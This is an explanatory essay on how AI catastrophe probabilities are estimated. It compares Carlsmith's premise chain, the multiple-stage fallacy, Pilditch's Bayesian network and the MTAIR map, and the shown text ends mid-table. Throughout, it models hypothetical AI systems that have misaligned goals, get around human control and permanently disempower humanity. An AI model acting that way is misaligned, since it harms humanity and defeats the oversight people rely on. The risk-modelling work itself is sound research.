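# Bayesian networks and scenario trees as alternatives to linear premise chains for AI risk

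## How a chain of premises yields a probability of AI catastrophe

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so people often use a premise chain instead. They write down a sequence of claims that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen, give each claim a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Premise chains are easy to read and dispute, which helps explain why they are so common in debates about how dangerous advanced AI is.

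Other fields combine probabilities differently. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. A fault tree works backwards from a bad outcome to the events that could produce it, while an event tree works forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. A scenario tree divides the future into mutually exclusive branches, each with its own probability and its own risk. Researchers have applied all of these to AI, often because they were dissatisfied with chains. How fair that criticism is depends on what a chain calculates and on the mistakes people make when filling one in.

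### Probabilities alone and together

The marginal probability of a claim is its probability with nothing else assumed. Its conditional probability is its probability if certain other claims are assumed to be true or false. The joint probability of several claims is the probability that they are all true. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30% and the overall chance that a football match will be called off is 20%, but the chance that it will be called off if it rains is 60%. The joint probability of rain and no match is 30% × 60%, or 18%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities would give 6%, which is too low by a factor of three.

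That shortcut works only when the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Two claims can be dependent even if neither affects the other. Heavy rain floods both railway lines and pitches, so late trains and lost matches tend to fall on the same days. Rain is a common cause, a factor that changes the probability of several claims and so makes them correlated.

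### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a leading example of a premise chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. By misalignment he means, roughly, that such a system would seek power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with its objectives.

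| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 14% |
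| 5. This scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the reduction comes from premises 3 and 5, each of which cuts the running probability by 60%. On premise 3, Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to build a system that behaves acceptably in the conditions it will meet, and how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing all control.

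Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he used low-end and high-end values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the six premises. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* again gives a figure above 10%, this time for the chance that Carlsmith will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. The 2021 figures are still the ones people analyze, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project has built a software version of the model behind them.

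### Why the multiplication is exact

In Carlsmith's list, each premise after the first carries a vertical bar, meaning "given", followed by the numbers of the premises before it. His 65% for premise 4 is therefore the probability of great damage in a world where people can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find aligned ones much harder to make. If great damage could happen only when the first three premises hold, his overall probability of it would be the product of the first four probabilities, 14%.

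With the conditions in place, the multiplication involves no approximation. For three claims the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability. It follows from the definition of the conditional probability P(B | A) as the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of A. Multiplying P(B | A) by P(A) therefore gives the joint probability, and the next factor extends it to C in the same way. The rule holds for any number of claims in any order, however strongly they depend on one another. Correlation between the premises doesn't refute a chain, because the factors already account for it if each is estimated conditional on all the earlier premises.

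There is some evidence that Carlsmith did this part of the job. As a check he recast the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again came to about 5%. The 35% is his figure for alignment being much harder with no assumption about incentives, whereas the 40% in the longer chain assumes that strong incentives exist. He explains the difference: where nobody has much reason to build such systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look worth deploying. Since he put strong incentives at 80%, the two figures together imply that he would rate the premise at only about 15% in a world without them. (Strictly, dropping a required premise can never lower a total, and 4.6% is a little below 5.1%. Carlsmith regards differences of that size as noise.)

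Trouble starts when someone multiplies marginal probabilities instead. Imagine a hidden factor that is true with probability 0.5. It might be that aligning advanced AI is a deep problem and not a shallow one. Three premises each have probability 0.9 if the hidden factor is true and 0.1 if it is false, and nothing else connects them. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 0.5, so multiplying the marginals gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The true joint probability comes from treating the two cases separately:

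0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

That is 36.5%, nearly three times as much. The chain rule gives the same answer when each factor is conditional on the earlier premises. The first premise has probability 0.5. Learning that it is true raises the probability of the hidden factor from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second premise now has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With two premises true, the probability of the hidden factor rises to about 0.99, and the third premise has probability 0.89. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 36.5%.

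This error compounds as the chain gets longer. With six such premises, multiplying the marginals gives 1.6%, while the true figure is about 27%. A partial adjustment is not enough. In the three-premise case, someone who moves only halfway from 0.5 to each correct factor gets 23%, which is still too low.

Premises can also be negatively correlated. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into adopting controls that prevent the next one, in which case premise 4 would make premise 5 less likely. Carlsmith discusses such corrective responses at length, though he thinks a world that has let things get that far is in serious trouble.

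The conditions are easy to lose in retelling. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises and notes that he treats them as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith made each depend on the ones before. This does not affect Thorstad's argument, because he attacks the reasons for particular premises and does not multiply probabilities. But a reader who assigned a probability to each restated premise and multiplied them would greatly underestimate the risk. The later premises refer to "such" systems and "such" disempowerment, which exist only if the earlier premises are true. If every premise presupposed its predecessors in this way, the marginal probabilities would be the running products in the table above, and multiplying those together would give about 0.003% instead of Carlsmith's 5%.

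### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks people should not estimate probabilities by chains. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures left him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets had him at 75%. The low forecast may have been reasonable given what people knew in 2015, but it seems wrong to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have only an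 even chance at each of the others.

The part of the fallacy this case shows most clearly is the failure to condition. Silver certainly knew that the later factors should assume success at the earlier stages. But people change their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it, so their estimates of the later factors still depend too much on their old beliefs. This is the same insufficient adjustment as in the three-premise example, and the person making it believes it is complete.

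Reluctance to give extreme probabilities is a separate source of error. Someone who never goes above 90% for anything cannot put a conjunction of six premises above about 53%, or one of twenty above about 12%, whatever the evidence. A sceptic can exploit this by listing more premises. But a long chain need not produce a low probability if the person estimating it is willing to use high numbers. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a personal estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author recalls going through eleven claims and arriving at about 37.5%. A straight product of eleven factors can reach that figure only if they average about 91%. The author found the result too high to believe and lowered it to 3.38% to account for biases and considerations outside the model, then raised it again within about a year.

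The remaining part is neglecting other routes to the outcome. A chain gives the probability that every listed premise is true, but the outcome may come about without some of them. Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Carlsmith accepts this for his own argument and calls estimates from his premises lower bounds, because a laboratory might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, with no strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but that is a guess the chain doesn't help him make. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the report, one reader pointed out the step from a 5% chance of scenarios in which all six premises hold to a 5% chance of catastrophe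 from power-seeking AI in general.

One surprising nomination is weak evidence for a general bias, especially since people chose the example because it was surprising. Carlsmith's own premises have been put to something closer to a test. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, to assess them. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the group's direct estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%, whereas the product of its median answers to the separate premises is about 0.2%. Forecasters' failure to condition each premise on the earlier ones could explain this fivefold gap. Some patterns of disagreement among the forecasters could also explain it, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their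 medians. Nor is the direct estimate necessarily more accurate than the product.

### What defenders of chains reply

Adding a requirement to a conjunction can lower its probability but never raise it. People are prone to forget this and commit the conjunction fallacy, rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. Carlsmith makes this point against the obvious remedy for the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to use fewer premises or estimate the conclusion directly. A single probability for "AI catastrophe by 2070" may hide half a dozen things that all have to happen, and a bias in one estimation method does not show that another is better.

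A chain also shows where forecasters disagree, which the totals alone (1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith) would not. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). For the step from great damage to the permanent loss of human power, they gave 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%.

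Replacing the chain with a list of ways for things to go wrong introduces a different problem of the same size. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, another forum post, describes the error of listing many routes to an outcome and adding up their probabilities. Slight overestimates accumulate, and the total can be made as large as one likes by adding more routes. Addition is also correct only for routes that are mutually exclusive. The probabilities of ten independent routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 65%.

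### The argument in 2026

The dispute is still going on. In early 2026 a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. (Soares has also run the chain in reverse, listing what must go right for humanity to survive.) The reviewer named five things that could prevent the disaster and gave each a probability:

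- nobody ever builds such systems (10%);
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%);
- better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training fails (70%);
- an alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%);
- the systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

For catastrophe all five must fail, so the total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that this estimate suffers from every part of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, replying that each figure explicitly assumed the other safeguards had failed. Harms grants that the most obvious mistakes are absent, but does not think that stating a condition is the same as reasoning under it. He objects in particular to Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to general uncertainty about each step. As a counterexample, he splits the next century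 into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% feels reasonable for a year about which one knows nothing. Multiplying these chances implies a 63% chance of extinction, so the same method can also support a pessimistic conclusion.

The total depends heavily on the conditioning, as the second and third safeguards show. Whether each one works depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training had failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and one might then expect better methods to fail 60% of the time instead of 30%. That change alone doubles the total to 5.2%. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what to believe about alignment research if the easy approach has already failed. Bentham's Bulldog may have considered that question and still settled on 30%.

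Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. One rogue system might do enormous harm even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually lose control through competition with machines. Deliberate misuse is another route, though Bentham's Bulldog had separately put it at about 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms argues that the near-miss safeguard also requires several things to happen, since people would have to notice the danger, join forces against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. A commenter on his post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, replied that the negation of a conjunction is a disjunction, so if doom needs many things to go wrong, safety needs only one of them to go right. The logic is correct but doesn't answer Harms, because each thing that could go right may itself have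 several requirements. An accurate model of the problem combines "and" and "or" at different levels, which a chain cannot do because it uses only "and".

Anyone who fills in a chain must therefore mentally condition each premise on all the earlier ones, including what they imply about hidden common causes, and then remember to adjust the result for routes missing from the list. An alternative justifies its added complexity if it takes over at least one of these tasks. It can make conditioning easier by including the common causes in the model, so that experts answer narrower questions and the calculation updates the probabilities. It can also represent several routes to the same outcome separately and combine them without double-counting the overlaps. Some methods attempt both.

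## How a Bayesian network represents premises that depend on one another

A person filling in a premise chain has to estimate the probability of each premise conditional on the earlier ones. A Bayesian network breaks that task into smaller parts. Its builder decides which variables directly influence which others, then estimates the probabilities for each variable given only its direct influences. The other probabilities can then be calculated from these estimates. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the framework in the 1980s. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou et al., 2021) lists later uses in cancer care, engineering fault diagnosis and air pollution modelling.

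### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. A variable can have more than two possible values, but each one here is a claim that is either true or false. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability that the claim is true for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents has one probability, its prior.

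The football match from the previous section can serve as a small example, with some new figures. Rain can flood the pitch and stop the match, and it can also delay the trains. A floodlight failure stops the match too, and the club usually refunds the tickets when the match is off.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | 30% |
| Floodlights fail | none | 10% |
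| Trains run late | rain | 50% if it rains, 10% if not |
| Match is off | rain, floodlights | 100% if the lights fail, 60% if it rains and the lights work, otherwise 0% |
| Club pays refunds | match | 90% if the match is off, otherwise 0% |

To get the probability of any complete state of affairs, one takes the matching row from each table and multiplies. The chance that it rains, the lights work, the trains are late, the match is off and the club pays refunds is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 7.3%. In general:

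P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the chain rule with most of the conditions removed. The variables are ordered so that parents always come before their children. The chain rule makes each factor conditional on every earlier variable, so the factor for refunds would depend on rain, floodlights, trains and match. The network assumes that once the values of a variable's parents are known, the other earlier variables don't affect its probability, so the factor for refunds depends only on the match. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* explains that these assumptions and the tables together determine a joint probability for all the variables. The probability of any claim is then the sum of the probabilities of the states in which it is true. In this example, the match has a 26% chance of being off.

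### Chains, common causes and common effects

In the network rain → match off → refunds, rain makes refunds more likely only by making it more likely that the match is off. Someone who already knows that the match is off should put the probability of refunds at 90% whatever the weather. Textbooks call this arrangement a chain, which is confusing here because it is more restrictive than a premise chain. It has no arrow from the first variable to the last, whereas a premise chain allows every premise to depend directly on all the earlier ones.

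Rain can both delay trains and cause a match to be called off (late trains ← rain → match off). Learning that the trains are late raises the chance that the match is off from 26% to 47%, because late trains are evidence of rain. For someone who can see that it is raining, the chance is 64% whether or not the trains are late.

Rain and floodlight failure have a common effect (rain → match off ← floodlights fail). The two causes start out independent and become dependent only when someone learns about the effect. If the match is off, the probability of rain rises from 30% to 73%. If we then learn that the floodlights failed, it falls back to 30%, because the failure fully accounts for the cancellation, which is then no longer evidence of rain. Statisticians call this explaining away. Neither cause influences the other and they have no common cause, yet anyone who knows that the match is off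 should treat them as negatively correlated. News of refunds would also make them dependent, because refunds are evidence that the match is off.

In the first two arrangements, the outer variables are independent given the middle one, so observational data on these three variables cannot distinguish between the two arrangements, as Kitson and colleagues point out. An arrow therefore need not stand for a cause and may only help represent a joint probability. Reading it causally is a further assumption, which is needed to work out what a policy would change.

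The previous section's example, in which a hidden factor affects three premises, is a Bayesian network with one common cause. Its builder supplies only the probability of the factor and the probability of each premise with and without it. These numbers determine how the probability of each premise changes when the earlier ones are assumed true, so the builder doesn't have to estimate that change, which people tend to get wrong.

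### What a missing arrow claims

A premise chain corresponds to a network in which every premise has an arrow from every earlier one. Such a network assumes no independence, so it can represent any pattern of correlation, but its tables need 63 probabilities for six true-or-false premises. Carlsmith needed only six because he wanted only the probability that all his premises are true, which uses one row from each table. The other rows matter for working out what happens when a premise is false.

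Leaving out arrows shrinks the tables. The football network needs 10 probabilities, while a fully connected network of five variables would need 31. But each missing arrow is a claim of independence, given the parents, that can be false. By omitting an arrow from rain to floodlights, the builder claims that storms never cut the football ground's power. A doubtful omission is harder to spot than a doubtful probability, because the probability is listed in a table, while critics have to think of the missing link themselves.

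### Pilditch's network of 11 variables

In the competition essay *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Toby Pilditch (2022) applied the method to Carlsmith's question, asking how likely it is that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause an existential catastrophe. Pilditch works on reasoning under uncertainty and describes himself as no expert on AI. By AGI he means a system capable enough to raise concerns about misaligned goals and evasion of human control. He borrows part of the network's structure from the analysis of criminal cases. The AGI must have the means (enough power), the motive (a misaligned goal) and the opportunity (a way around human control). Someone must also have built it, and people's incentive to build and deploy it affects the outcome too.

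The table gives his central values for 2070, with shortened names for the variables.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: building AGI is feasible and affordable | none | 65% |
| Design: a viable design exists | none | 65% |
| Opacity: builders cannot recognize the AGI's dangerous features | none | 50% |
| Blindness: users do not understand the setting they put it in | none | 40% |
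| Susceptibility: that setting offers the means to cause a catastrophe | none | 20% |
| Misalignment: the AGI has a misaligned goal | design, blindness | 80% with both, 60% with design only, otherwise 0% |
| Escape: it can get around human control | design, blindness | 80% with both, 60% with design only, otherwise 0% |
| Power: it is able to cause a catastrophe | design, susceptibility | 100% with both, otherwise 0% |
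| Incentive: people want to build and deploy it | misalignment, escape, power, opacity | 1% to 80% |
| Construction: someone builds it | hardware, design, incentive | 95% with all three, 50% without incentive, otherwise 0% |
| Catastrophe | misalignment, escape, power, construction, incentive | 95% with all five, 10% if only incentive is missing, otherwise 0% |

Most of the tables work largely as logic gates, with a zero wherever some necessary condition is absent. Incentive is the exception. If the dangers are opaque, Pilditch sets it at 80%, following Carlsmith, whatever the system is really like. If builders can see the dangers, it depends on what they see:

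| What the builders see | Incentive if the AGI has the power to cause a catastrophe | Incentive if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and able to escape control | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
| Aligned but able to escape control | 30% | 70% |
| Aligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

Pilditch calls these figures speculative. He gives almost every number in the model a margin of uncertainty and, for each year, runs the network 10,000 times, drawing values at random from within those margins. The average probability of catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. Assuming someone has built AGI, the average is 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100.

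The 2070 figure is easy to check by hand from the central values. A catastrophe requires hardware, design and susceptibility, and where there is both a design and susceptibility, power is certain. Misalignment and escape must both be present as well. Given a design, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.8 if users are blind to the setting and 0.6 × 0.6 if they are not, which averages 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.472. The probability that all these conditions hold is therefore:

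0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.472 = 0.0399

In this 4% of cases, people want the system 80% of the time if its dangers are opaque and 1% of the time if they are visible, or 40.5% overall. If they want it, construction and catastrophe follow with probability 0.95 × 0.95. If they do not, the probability is 0.50 × 0.10. The total is:

0.0399 × (0.405 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.0158

The central values give about 1.6%, close to the simulated 1.68%. The difference probably comes from the random draws. For example, draws for an input of 1% with a margin of 5 points cannot fall below zero, so their average is above 1%. The same hand calculation gives 32.2% for construction by 2070, and Pilditch reports 31.55%.

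The network treats hardware and design as independent, which is questionable. They have no link and no common parent, so the chance of having both is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% was his probability that building such systems becomes both possible and affordable, which seems to cover design and hardware together. Pilditch takes the hardware figure from a separate analysis of computing costs and gives design the same 65%. Using a single 65% for both would raise the probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 2.4%. Hardware and design are also probably positively correlated, because cheap computing makes it easier to find a design that works. The network also has no variable for how hard alignment is, the most important common cause in the previous section's examples.

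### Which way dependence moves the answer

The last variable in Pilditch's network has five parents, with marginal probabilities of 44% for misalignment, 44% for escape, 13% for power, 66% for incentive and 32% for construction. Treating the parents as independent and applying the 95% and 10% from the final table gives a 0.54% probability of catastrophe, about a third of the correct figure.

Most of the shortfall comes from design, which is a common cause of misalignment, escape, power and construction. All four require a viable design, so each of their marginal probabilities already includes the 65% probability of having one. Multiplying the four marginals counts that 65% four times instead of once, which alone makes the product too low by a factor of 3.6, although errors elsewhere partly cancel this.

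The largest of those other errors comes from treating incentive as independent of what builders know. Builders who can see that a system is both misaligned and uncontrollable hardly ever want it, so incentive is weakest when the other conditions for catastrophe hold. Fixing incentive at its average value of 66% while leaving the rest of the network unchanged raises the estimate to 2.4%, which is 1.5 times what it should be. This error works in the opposite direction from ignoring the positive dependence among premises, which made the estimate too low.

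Pilditch's own claim is less balanced. He writes that oversimplifying structure and leaving influences hidden can produce "wildly overconfident predictions". His results do not include a run of the full network with its links removed, so the case for this rests on general argument and some small examples. In one of them, AGI is feasible with probability 30% and somebody builds it with probability 80% if it is, which makes 24%. He then adds incentive, with a probability of 60%. Given feasibility, the chance of construction is now 90% with incentive and 5% without. As Pilditch's 2023 revision of the essay writes out in full, the total falls to:

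0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.168

The estimate falls from 24% to 17% because the new figures lower the chance of construction given feasibility from 80% to 56% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). He treats the drop as the error caused by leaving incentive out, but starting from 56% would have given 16.8% without mentioning incentive. The example shows that spelling out an influence can make people revise a careless number, but not that the simpler structure was biased. With other figures, the revision could just as well have gone upwards.

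His other illustration is a story about Abraham Lincoln, who refused to count two reports as corroboration if both went back to one source. Lincoln was right, but he was weighing evidence for a single claim. Two reports with a shared source support a claim less than two independent ones would, so overlooking the source makes one too confident. When several premises must all be true, however, a shared cause makes the whole set more probable than the product of the marginals. Calling the resulting 0.54% overconfident about safety would mean calling the 2.4% overconfident about danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that neglecting how factors interact can lead to underestimates as well as overestimates of AI risk.

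Pilditch also objects to premise chains as such, saying that multiplying conditional probabilities implies a single path from cause to effect. That is a mistake about the chain rule, which makes no assumption about causes. A properly conditioned chain can be read off his own network:

| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises |
|---|---|
| Viable design | 65% |
| Affordable hardware | 65% |
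| Susceptible setting, and therefore power | 20% |
| Misalignment | 68% |
| Escape from control | 69% |
| Incentive | 40.5% |
| Construction | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% |

The chain's product is 1.46%. It omits a second route, which adds 0.12 percentage points, in which people have no incentive to build the system but somebody builds it anyway and it causes a catastrophe. The network includes both routes and adds their probabilities without double-counting.

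The two methods differ more in the estimates they require from the person filling them in. To put escape at 69% in the chain, that person has to notice that misalignment is evidence of blindness, raising its probability from 40% to 47%, and that blindness makes escape more likely. The incentive figure is even harder to estimate. Few would answer 40.5% if asked how likely people are to want a powerful system that is misaligned and beyond their control. That figure is an average over two very different situations, one where builders can see the danger and one where they cannot, and the network uses a separate estimate for each.

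### Fixing one variable and updating the others

One can also update a network on new evidence by fixing a variable at its observed value, discarding every state of affairs that conflicts with it, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to use such networks to monitor cyber risk, and in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* they describe this updating as central to the method's design. An observation can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows as well as along it. The following table, again calculated from Pilditch's central values for 2070, has one column for learning that someone has built AGI and another for learning that a catastrophe has taken place.

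| Variable | Before any news | Someone has built AGI | A catastrophe has taken place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Opacity | 50% | 56% | 93% |
| Blindness | 40% | 39% | 54% |
| Misalignment | 44% | 65% | 100% |
| Power | 13% | 19% | 100% |
| Incentive | 66% | 73% | 92% |
| Catastrophe | 1.6% | 4.9% | 100% |

A list of marginal probabilities would not support any of these revisions, because it does not record how a change in one claim affects the rest. The change in the probability of opacity is an example of reasoning from effect to cause. Builders are more likely to go ahead when they cannot see the dangers, so the existence of an AGI is mild evidence that they couldn't see them, and a catastrophe is much stronger evidence. The probability of catastrophe is 2.9% if the dangers are certain to be opaque and 0.2% if they are certain to be visible, which makes opacity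 one of the most important variables in the model. Much of this gap depends on the assumption that builders who can see that a system is misaligned and beyond control will want it only 1% of the time. A reader who expects competition to push builders on regardless would choose a higher number.

Explaining away appears here too. If nobody has built AGI by 2070, the probability that the hardware was available falls from 65% to 48%. If we also learn that a viable design existed, the probability falls further, to 31%, because the lack of a design can no longer explain the failure. If we instead learn that there was no viable design, the probability returns to 65%, because the lack of a design is enough to explain the failure.

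Fixing construction as true also separates the danger of AGI from the question of when it will arrive. In the model, construction requires both hardware and design, so both become certain and their 65% figures drop out of the calculation. This was useful to Pilditch, who remarked in the 2023 revision that several inputs, especially the feasibility of building AGI, had probably risen since the release of newer GPT models. Higher values for hardware and design would raise his 1.68% but leave the 5.32% unchanged. The increase from 5.32% in 2070 to 11.22% in 2100 therefore comes from his assumption that opacity, blindness and susceptibility will all grow over time, not from better hardware or designs.

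Observing a variable is different from changing it. If an observer learns that people want to build and deploy AGI, the probability of catastrophe rises only to 2.2%, because people mostly want systems that look safe, so their enthusiasm is some evidence of safety. If a large subsidy instead makes people want AGI regardless of what they know about it, their enthusiasm is no longer evidence of safety, and the probability is 3.6%. Calculating the second figure means ignoring the arrows into the incentive variable and keeping the arrows out of it. This step makes sense only if the arrows represent causes, so the network's answer to a policy question is only as reliable as its causal assumptions.

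### Why loops are not allowed

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a cycle, but feedback is common in the situations that worry people about AI. For example, two rival laboratories may each be more likely to cut corners on safety if the other does. The natural diagram has an arrow from each laboratory to the other, so no ordering puts parents before children, and the derivation from the chain rule fails.

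When two laboratories' decisions each depend on the other's, their conditional probability tables may fit many joint distributions or none. If each laboratory copies the other exactly, it cuts corners with probability 100% if its rival does and 0% if its rival does not. Multiplying the matching rows gives a 100% probability that both cut corners and a 100% probability that neither does, which add up to 200%. The tables are in fact compatible with any probability from 0% to 100% that both cut corners. Suppose instead that laboratory A cuts corners with probability 90% if B does and 10% if B does not, while B cuts corners half the time whatever A does. No joint distribution can satisfy both tables, because A's implies that the decisions are correlated and B's implies that they are independent.

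A network without loops avoids both problems, since any set of tables determines exactly one joint probability distribution. *Directed Cycles in Belief Networks* (2013) names the lack of a consistent starting distribution as the main obstacle to allowing loops. There are mathematical ways around this, such as the generalized network in *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (2023), which permits loops. The usual, simpler remedy is to copy the variables.

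In a dynamic Bayesian network, each variable has a separate node for every time step, and the arrows between steps run only forward in time. What each of two laboratories does in 2030 can depend on what the other did in 2029. The laboratories influence each other over the years, but no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) gives a medical example in which glucose stimulates the release of insulin, and insulin then lowers glucose. Tracking both over time makes it possible to model this loop even if it never reaches equilibrium.

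Making a variable depend on its own previous value adds parameters, because the previous value becomes another parent, and each additional true-or-false parent doubles the size of the variable's table. If the same tables apply at every time step, the builder has to specify them only once. But AI changes quickly, so a table that suits 2027 may be wrong for 2035, and each period might need its own.

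Pilditch calculates a separate network for each year, with inputs that drift upwards and no arrows from one year to the next. In the model, a near miss in 2045 therefore cannot make builders more cautious in 2046. He often mentions such warning shots when justifying his numbers, but he has to average their influence into the tables in advance. The lack of arrows between years also makes his conditional estimate for 2070, 5.32%, hard to interpret, as he acknowledges in a footnote. The estimate assumes that someone has built AGI by then but ignores when, so a system completed in 2069 counts the same as one that has been running for thirty years. He suggests a dynamic version of the network to fix this.

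## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Pilditch's network has a single variable for whether an AGI has a misaligned goal. Researchers disagree about dozens of questions that bear on its probability, including whether advanced AI will pursue goals at all, how suddenly it will arrive and which kinds of research could make it safe. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) aimed to map these disagreements in one diagram and then attach probabilities to them. Its members published a preliminary diagram in 2021, but the working calculation they released in 2023 used Carlsmith's six premises instead.

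### From Cottier and Shah's map to MTAIR

In August 2019 the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram meant to show which assumptions lead people to favour one argument about AI risk over another. Its boxes contain controversial hypotheses, approaches to safety and failure scenarios, and its arrows show which boxes support or undermine others. Three of the hypotheses are that the first AGI will behave like a single agent with open-ended goals, that existing machine learning methods will scale up to human-level ability, and that this ability will arrive in a sudden jump. Cottier and Shah left out premises that most safety researchers already accepted.

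Readers pointed out that the diagram had no box for when AGI would arrive, for deliberate misuse or for how cautious AI researchers would be. One reader noticed that no arrow ran from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many Powerful AIs", although the first seems to make the second more likely. Another asked why an arrow led to one box and not to a different one, and was told that the suggested link was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weak links is sensible in a drawing, but in a Bayesian network a missing arrow represents an assumption of independence, so adding probabilities would not have been enough to turn the diagram into one. In October 2021 a reader started rebuilding the diagram in Bayesian network software, intending to assign probabilities, then paused to ask whether a newer version existed.

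By then MTAIR was already publishing its diagram, explaining it part by part in a series of online posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The team hoped that readers' criticism would serve as informal elicitation. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, Cottier was on the team, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year. In June 2022 the team summarized the work in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

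### What the map contains

The map is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do, or can quickly learn to. The team built it in Analytica, a program in which users draw a model as a diagram and calculate results from it. Each module of the map contains related variables, and the modules fall into six main groups.

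| Part of the map | Main question | What the answer informs |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and priors | How hard is it to make a system slightly more intelligent, at human level and beyond? | Arrival date, takeoff |
| Paths to HLMI | When will HLMI arrive, and by what technical route? | Takeoff, time left for safety research |
| Takeoff | How suddenly will AI and the economy then advance, and will one project pull ahead? | Chance of correcting mistakes, chance that one project dominates |
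| Learned optimization | Will training produce systems that pursue goals of their own? | Deception, ease of correction |
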